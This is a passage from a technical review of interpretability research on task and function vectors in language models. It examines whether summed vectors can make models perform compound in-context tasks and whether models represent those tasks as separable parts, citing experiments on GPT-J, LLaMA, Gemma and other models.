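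Todd and colleagues built their antonym vector from 100 prompts, and it makes GPT-J produce opposites. Averaging the words in those prompts would not explain this, because it would lose the relation between each word and its opposite. The average input and the average output would both be roughly "some adjective", a pattern that fits copying just as well as antonyms.

In a weaker but more plausible version of the account, pretrained models have already learned the capitals and the letters, and the vector only has to indicate which task to perform. It may convey about as much as one example would, and one example such as "a → A" doesn't show whether to capitalize every letter or switch each letter's case. This explains why the vector handles one-way tasks, copying and antonyms, without relying on the rank of any matrix. It doesn't explain why one vector couldn't mean "switch the case".

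Dong and colleagues' results for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA partly support comparing a task vector to a single example. On factual tasks, the vector scored 69% with no examples in the prompt, and one example without the vector scored 70%. On joined tasks, the vector scored 51%, between the scores for one example (45%) and two (56%). But the vector did much better than one example on translation (74% against 58%) and on one-way grammatical tasks (85% against 56%). These gaps don't refute the comparison, because an averaged example could be more useful than a typical one, but they show that the vector often outperforms an ordinary example.

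In principle, one vector is enough for a joined task if the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the model stores the case of a letter as $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, and its later layers compute

$$(1 - 2s)\,c$$

where the injected vector sets $s$. With $s = 0$ the model copies the case, and with $s = 1$ it switches it. The vector then only selects an operation that the model has learned, and the query determines the direction. Whether real models contain such a switch for letters or verb forms is an open question.

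Yang and colleagues' finding that injected vectors pass through later layers almost linearly may be only weak evidence for the simplified theory, because it comes from sentiment classification, where raising the scores of "positive" and "negative" together already helps. The linear effect they fitted was the same for every query, so it could not by itself turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Their method of training vectors would be a good way to test this limit. If gradient descent found one vector that switched case, the failure would come from how researchers extract vectors. Yang and colleagues did not include a joined task.

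### Using several vectors

If a vector carries about as much information as one example, several vectors might carry a rule that needs several examples. Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts of one to four worked examples and a query. They replaced the hidden state either at the final arrow only or at every arrow, taking each arrow's vector from a different ten-example prompt. The table gives average percentage accuracy on joined tasks for the larger LLaMA and for Pythia, another open model.

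| Examples in prompt | LLaMA 13B: no vector | LLaMA 13B: one | LLaMA 13B: several | Pythia 12B: no vector | Pythia 12B: one | Pythia 12B: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – | 10.3 | 42.3 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 57.9 | 59.4 | 60.3 |

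The extra vectors helped in every row, but only by 1.3 to 2.1 points in LLaMA and by less than 1 point in Pythia. Adding one ordinary example to the prompt alongside a single vector raised accuracy by about 10 points in both models. Dong and colleagues note that only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, so the model relies on it most. The table also shows the weakness on joined tasks in a second model family, although both families date from 2023.

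*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied other rules that one example can't define. In one task, LLaMA 7B had to answer 1 if a string had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. With examples, it was right 78% of the time when the strings contained only the letters a and b. With a task vector averaged over many prompts, it scored 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also inserted the hidden states from all the example answers into a prompt with random, uninformative examples, and these distributed vectors gave 66%. Over five such tests, prompting averaged 68%, the single vector 57% and the distributed vectors 61%, so spreading the information over several positions recovered only part of the difference.

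Injecting vectors at more token positions doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues injected function vectors at the last five tokens of a zero-shot prompt instead of only the last one, average accuracy fell by 5 points. With trained vectors, it rose by 3 points.

Tasks whose answers have several parts also seem to need several vectors. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) conclude from 3,096 tasks in Llama 3 8B that complex tasks rely on separate vectors for their subtasks. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a vector taken from the colon before the answer didn't carry over to the answer's later parts. Injecting hidden states at the commas before those parts restored some of the accuracy. If the same holds for a composed vector, it may produce the first part of a long answer and fail on the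 rest.

Another option is to replace the fixed vector with a matrix. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compute the injected vector from the query's own final hidden state $h$:

$$v = Wh$$

Kwon and colleagues choose $W$ by regression, so that adding $v$ changes the hidden state as closely as possible to the way worked examples would. On eight classification tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 75%, compared with 71% for task vectors like Hendel and colleagues' and 83% for prompting with examples. The gain over task vectors may not come from the matrix alone, because the methods also take their vectors from different parts of the model. A matrix could represent the switch between "a" and "A", and multiplying two matrices would preserve the order of a chain, but Kwon and colleagues tested neither.

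### When the answer is the query plus an offset

A different theory gives conditions under which adding task vectors should work. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, describe tasks in which the answer is roughly the query plus the task vector, as in word-vector analogies. In their model, every word has a part $b$ that identifies it and a perpendicular part $a$ that represents the task:

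$$x = 0.1a + b, \qquad y = a + b, \qquad x + a = 1.1a + b \approx y$$

A one-layer transformer with ordinary attention provably learns this arithmetic when it trains on questions and answers. When it instead trains on prompts made of word pairs, its task vectors also pick up features of particular words, and errors remain.

The proof also covers new tasks whose vectors are combinations of known task vectors with no negative weights. It requires the vectors of different tasks to be perpendicular and the new answers to have the same structure as before. So a sum should work when each task shifts a separate property of the word by a fixed amount. The parallelogram sum contains a negative weight, so the proof does not apply to it directly. Opiełka and colleagues also measured high cosines between real function vectors, which shows that they are far from perpendicular unless what they share is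 removed first.

Turning "actor" into the French "actrice" comes close to meeting these conditions, since one step changes the language and the other the gender. When Yang and colleagues injected the sum of their vectors for the two steps, the model was much more accurate than without a vector, and also more accurate than when prompted with examples. This is the best evidence so far that a plain sum can chain two transformations of one word in a language model. It conflicts with the rank-one calculation, in which the sum would give an even mixture of different answers. However, Yang and colleagues do not report testing the French vector alone, which might already get some of the words right. They also trained their vectors, so extracted vectors might not work as well.

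The offset theory correctly predicts that case switching fails, since no fixed offset works in both directions, but it wrongly predicts that antonym tasks fail too. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual tasks with one-token answers, such as naming capitals. For such tasks, their theory suggests testing sums of task vectors first on pairs of tasks that each change a different property in one direction.

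## Whether models represent a compound task as separate parts

If the sum of two vectors makes a model perform a compound task, it is tempting to conclude that the model itself represents the task in two parts. Set out in full, that argument needs four premises:

1. A composed vector makes the model perform the compound task.
2. None of its component vectors does so alone.
3. The composed vector does more than raise the probability of likely answers.
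4. The model uses the same parts when it performs the task from examples, without an injected vector.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about unaided performance. The other premises are about interventions, and a model might respond to the sum of the parts' vectors even if it normally does the task another way. Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can also work it out by doubling 28 when asked, but that doesn't show how they usually get the answer.

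### Is the whole sum necessary?

Composed vectors produce the compound behavior in some cases, such as naming the capital of the last country in a list in GPT-J, but fail in others. So the argument can hold only for particular tasks in particular models.

Researchers who composed vectors mostly didn't report how each component scored alone, so it is mostly unknown whether the components would fail without each other. If First-Capital alone did almost as well as the full sum, for example, the sum's success would be no evidence about whether the model represents the task as separate parts.

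### Rebuilding a vector from its words

A vector could also work by priming, which means making a set of suitable answers more probable, from which the model then picks the one that best fits the query. Todd and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with single-task vectors. They used a method called the logit lens, passing each vector $v$ through the model's last step, which converts a hidden state into a probability for every token. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the one for plurals gave words such as "cards" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "negate", and the French one gave mostly nonsense.

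They then built new vectors that promote the same words. Let $D(v)$ be the probabilities read off a vector and $Q_{100}$ the original vector's probabilities restricted to its top 100 tokens. The rebuilt vector is

$$\hat{v}_{100} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathrm{CE}(Q_{100}, D(v))$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the two sets of probabilities match. If the top words were all that mattered, the rebuilt vector should work as well as the original. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

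| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83 | 58 | 29 |
| Singular to plural | 47 | 23 | 27 |
| Capitalize | 71 | 6 | 52 |
| Antonym | 48 | 5 | 40 |
| English to French | 45 | 5 | 42 |
| Present to past tense | 20 | 4 | 7 |

Priming could therefore explain much of the effect on capital cities. If a vector promotes capital cities in general, the model only has to select the one that belongs to the country in the prompt. Priming can hardly explain capitalization, because promoting "Vanilla" and "Actor" doesn't help the model produce "Cat" from "cat". On that task, the rebuilt vector scored about as low as GPT-J does without a vector.

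A small boost to *every* capitalized word might still be enough, since GPT-J tends to repeat the query anyway. The vector rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens reached 52%, but this is poor evidence for priming. GPT-J's hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions, so 50,000 scores largely determine the vector, and the rebuilt one would keep most of whatever else the original contained. The low scores are also inconclusive, because GPT-J normalizes a hidden state before turning it into probabilities. This discards the state's length, so a rebuilt vector can match the words and still be too short or too long to work.

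Newer models show less sign of priming. Nadaf used the logit lens to decode vectors for plurals, the past tense and Spanish translation that worked more than 90% of the time, and found fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where these vectors work best, but training a correction for each layer raised the average share of correct answers only from 1.8% to 2.3%. The exception was the vector for giving a word's first letter. In base Llama 3.1 8B, about 82% of that vector's top tokens were single characters, though not the right ones for particular words. Priming could be more important for this task, because it would narrow the choice to a few dozen tokens.

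All these tests used vectors for single tasks. For composed vectors, the best evidence against priming is still that GPT-J's direct vector for the last country's capital did much worse than the sum, even though it should have primed capitals too. A better test would be to rebuild the composed vector from its top 100 words and inject the rebuilt vector into the same lists.

### Two ways to compute g(f(x))

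Khandelwal and Pavlick (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025; ICML 2026) looked for the intermediate result $f(x)$ in models performing chained tasks unaided. They used 18 tasks, including translating a word's antonym, giving the birth year of a film's director, and adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt had ten examples that showed only inputs and final answers.

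Models that could do each step sometimes couldn't do the chain. Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the queries for which it could do every step, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it didn't shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. So even two excellent component vectors might not produce a chain, because the model itself sometimes fails to connect the steps.

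Khandelwal and Pavlick then applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3 3B, using queries where the model got both the individual steps and the full chain right. For antonyms in Spanish, the English antonym became prominent partway through the layers, before the Spanish answer. For the birth year of a film's director, the director's name was not detectable before the year appeared. Results also differed between adding 10 and doubling and adding 100 and doubling, although the two tasks have the same form. In 82% of queries, the trace of the intermediate result was either strong or almost absent. Accuracy was only weakly related to the trace ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks), so the model can answer correctly with or without a strong trace.

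For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one fixed offset from the input's embedding, the vector the model starts with, to the vector that represents the answer at the output. The better this offset predicted new answers, the weaker the trace of the intermediate step ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks, and 0.66 on average across the models they tested). Perhaps a model takes a shortcut when training has already placed the inputs and final answers in a simple arrangement, and works through the steps otherwise.

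The relation is less certain than those figures suggest. It is based on only 12 tasks, and $r^2$ fell to 0.30 when the intermediate result was decoded with a different method. The measure may also favor tasks whose answers resemble each other. If all birth years have similar vectors, an offset from any film to an average year will fit well without capturing anything about directors.

An intermediate result may be present even if researchers find no trace of it. Nadaf found ten combinations of task and model in which a function vector worked but the logit lens didn't reveal the answer. A small neural network trained to decode the hidden states recovered the answer in five of them.

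A causal test gives better evidence for the tasks that do leave a trace. Khandelwal and Pavlick inserted a hidden state into Llama 3 3B while it was finding the Spanish antonym of one word. The state came from a donor prompt that asked for the antonym of a *different* word in another language, such as German. Averaged over several pairs of languages, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the other word's antonym in the receiving prompt's language rose by 0.20. The inserted state must therefore have contained that antonym in a form that the receiving prompt's translation step could use, as the idea of separate parts requires. But the score of the same antonym in the donor prompt's language rose by 0.24, so the state also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into that language.

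If GPT-J works like Llama 3 3B here, it represents a word such as "cold" before it produces "froid" from "hot" in Postmus and Abreu's French antonym task.

A model can use different operations to solve two tasks with the same formal structure. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) compares a number task and a letter task that both require several hops through a sequence. Attention heads solved the number task by repeatedly looking up positions and the letter task by repeatedly looking up symbols.

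### When each rule becomes available

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found more uniform evidence of separate steps. They tested 15 two-step tasks on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they blocked the model from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, so it could use only the information it had already gathered. One task turns "fast" into "Slow". When they blocked attention starting at an intermediate layer, the model answered "slow", applying the antonym rule but not the capitalization. When they started at a later layer, it gave the full answer. The researchers saw this pattern across their tasks, though they had deliberately chosen tasks whose steps are easy to tell apart.

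They also reversed the usual composition experiment. Instead of building a compound vector from simple ones, they extracted a vector from compound examples and asked whether it would make the model perform each step by itself. A score of 1 means that the vector did as well as prompting with examples of that step, and 0 means that it did nothing. For each step they used the layer with the best result. Averaging their scores for Llama 3.1 8B by type of task gives:

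| Compound tasks | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a word or fact, then change its form or language (9 tasks) | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Pick an item from a list, then transform it (6 tasks) | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 shows that the compound vector works, but not that it contains a separate part for naming capitals. The test for the second step gave the model a single word, such as "France". A vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list" should make the model answer "Paris", because France is the last item in a list of one. The same problem appears with capitalizing a word, which scored 0.99 when the first step was picking the last item but only 0.24 when the first step was finding an antonym.

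The 0.93 is more informative, because it shows that the vector from examples of French antonyms made the model answer with the English antonym almost as often as ordinary antonym examples did. At that layer, the vector evidently encodes the rule for finding the antonym but not the one for translating it into French.

The second step may have its own representation despite its low scores. If the translation rule arrives after the antonym rule, a vector from a later layer contains both and produces the French antonym, which counts as wrong on a test of plain translation. Subtracting the earlier vector from the later one might isolate translation, unless the difference between layers obscures it. The timing might also explain why sums fail, since Todd and colleagues injected their composed vectors at a single layer, whereas the model seems to receive the two rules at different depths.

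### Ordinary addition with an extra one

Suppose a prompt contains "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that infers the pattern will answer 7, the correct sum plus one. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced how Gemma 2 9B does this. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model gave the sum plus one 86% of the time.

They ran the model on two versions of each prompt, one with these altered sums and one with ordinary sums. Then they replaced the outputs of single attention heads in the first run with their outputs from the second, to see which heads moved the answer from 7 back towards 6. They found three groups of heads. At the wrong answer in an example, such as the 3 after "1+1=", some heads register that it differs from the model's prediction. Heads in later layers carry that discrepancy to the final equals sign, and a last group appears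 to combine it with the rest of the computation.

Replacing the outputs of six heads in the middle group reduced accuracy on the altered sums from 86% to 0%, while replacing six random heads had little effect. After the six middle-group heads were replaced, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so the replacement had removed the extra step and left the first step intact. If the model had learned the altered arithmetic as one indivisible task, the damage would probably have produced many kinds of errors.

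The extra step also worked when the first step was not addition. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", in which the model should copy the number, and this made 4 more probable. They used nine heads, including three weaker ones, and each supplied a different piece of the function. One promoted the number after the query, another suppressed the query itself, and a third promoted all larger digits. The pieces produced "+1" only when summed. This result comes closer than any other here to showing that part of a compound task can be moved to a task with a different first step by adding head outputs. However, the test measured changes in the model's scores for each digit rather than accuracy.

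The same six heads contributed when Gemma had to add two instead of one, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or encode letters with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They also contributed to addition in base 8, but the model often failed there because the correction depends on whether a digit carries over, and the mechanism transfers a fixed adjustment much better than a conditional one. Gemma correctly left the ordinary sum alone in 93% of cases that needed no correction, but it was right in only 14% of cases where only the last digit needed changing and 16% where both digits did.

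These findings may not generalize to French antonyms or lists, for two reasons. First, Gemma could already do ordinary addition and would have done it by default, so it had to infer only one of the two steps from the examples. Second, in Llama 2 7B, the heads that carry the "+1" are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are before layer 20. A function vector built in the usual way might therefore leave out the second step, even if the model represents it separately.

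The overlap in heads that Shi and colleagues measured is a different kind of evidence. They compared a composed vector with a direct one, but did not compare either vector with the model's unaided performance.

### Learning the parts from examples

Another way to test for separable parts, without looking inside the model, is to give it examples of the simple tasks and ask for the compound one. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) did this with artificial symbols. An asterisk might mean "capitalize" and parentheses "swap the two words", so a model that has seen each symbol alone should turn "(* bell * ford)" into "FORD BELL". In a second condition, the model also saw examples of the compound task itself. The first condition corresponds to a composed vector and the second to a direct one. These are Llama 2 70B's accuracies in percent.

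| Tasks combined | How they combine | Simple examples | Compound examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word; add one to a number | separate parts of the input | 97 | 100 |
| Put a word in the past tense; add one to a number | separate parts of the input | 80 | 100 |
| Swap two words; past tense | in steps | 62 | 98 |
| Add two written numbers; capitalize | in steps | 44 | 100 |
| Swap two words; capitalize | in steps | 37 | 100 |
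| Swap two words; give opposites | in steps | 0 | 37 |
| Remainder after division; sum plus one | in steps | 1 | 12 |

The model combined tasks well when each applied to its own part of the input, as when "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". When it had to apply the tasks in sequence to the same input, it scored between 0% and 62%. Showing it examples of the compound task usually fixed the low scores, except on the last two rows, where the model was also weak at one of the simple tasks. Larger models weren't reliably better at chaining tasks. On swapping and capitalizing, the first LLaMA scored 30% with 13 billion parameters and 13% with 65 billion.

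Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a proof about a simplified one-layer transformer. If the simple tasks depend on nearly independent features of the input, examples of both tasks help with the compound task at least as much as examples of either alone. If the features overlap, having both kinds of example brings no gain in at least one case. This resembles the idea that function vectors should add up when each changes a separate property of a word. Still, "684 cat" is an easy case of composition, because neither task uses the other's result.

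Models may fail on chained tasks because they lack reusable parts, or because they have the parts but don't infer from the prompt that both are needed. The 2025 study *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* supports the second explanation. It tested 12 models on nine compound tasks, using prompts that mixed examples of the simple tasks with a few of the compound one. Adding more simple examples usually lowered accuracy on the compound task. When the number for each simple task rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell by 7.5 percentage points.

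In a task that combined giving opposites with swapping two words, models often did only one of the two. As the prompt included more examples of opposites, they more often gave the opposites without swapping them. The models treated the simple examples as alternatives, much as Llama 3 8B divided its answers between two copying tasks. They selected which examples to follow mainly by their symbols.

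Writing out the intermediate result in the compound examples didn't reliably help, because models sometimes did both operations in the second step. It helped more to label each step and present every simple example as a chain with a missing step. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the compound one, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 81% to 87% and that of Mistral's 8x7B model from 71% to 88%, though Llama 2 7B got slightly worse. Many models can apparently use the parts if the prompt also shows where each belongs, but a plain sum of two vectors doesn't contain that information.

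*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models did better on a compound task when examples of its parts came first in the context. The task was a double exponential, in which the result of one exponential feeds into another, and the parts were the single exponentials.

### Three positions and their predictions

One position is that models generally represent compound tasks as separable parts. Sums should then work whenever the component vectors are good and the injection layer is suitable. The composed and direct vectors should also nearly match, apart from estimation error. The list results in the largest Llama 2 fit this position, as does Gemma's detachable "+1". The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is harder to explain, because its direct vector for the last country's capital worked well but the sum did not. A defender of this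 position would have to show that the First-Capital vector was poor or that the layer was wrong.

The opposite view is that a model forms one representation for each task, whatever the task's logical structure. Direct vectors should then beat sums, and a sum should succeed only where priming or one of its components would have been enough. This view would explain the failure in Llama 2 13B. It would not explain why GPT-J's composed vector for capitals beat the direct one so clearly, unless the First-Capital vector was enough by itself. Off-by-one addition is also a problem for this view, though ordinary addition may be a special case because models learn it so thoroughly in training.

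Khandelwal and Pavlick's results favor a third position, that models use parts for some compound tasks and not for others. This position best fits the mixed results of adding vectors, though partly because it is compatible with any mixture of successes and failures. Testing it requires predicting which sums will work, and the traces of intermediate results offer a way to do that. They suggest that in Llama 3 3B, the vectors for antonyms and Spanish should combine better than those for a film's director and a person's birth year.

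Even then, a successful sum for films wouldn't prove that the model works through the director. If one fixed offset led from films to directors and another from directors to birth years, the two would add up to an offset from films to birth years:

$$x + a = f(x), \quad f(x) + b = g(f(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; x + (a+b) = g(f(x))$$

A sum could then give the right year without the model ever identifying the director. To test for this, one could insert a hidden state from a prompt about another film, as in the antonym experiment, and see whether the answer changes to the birth year of that film's director.
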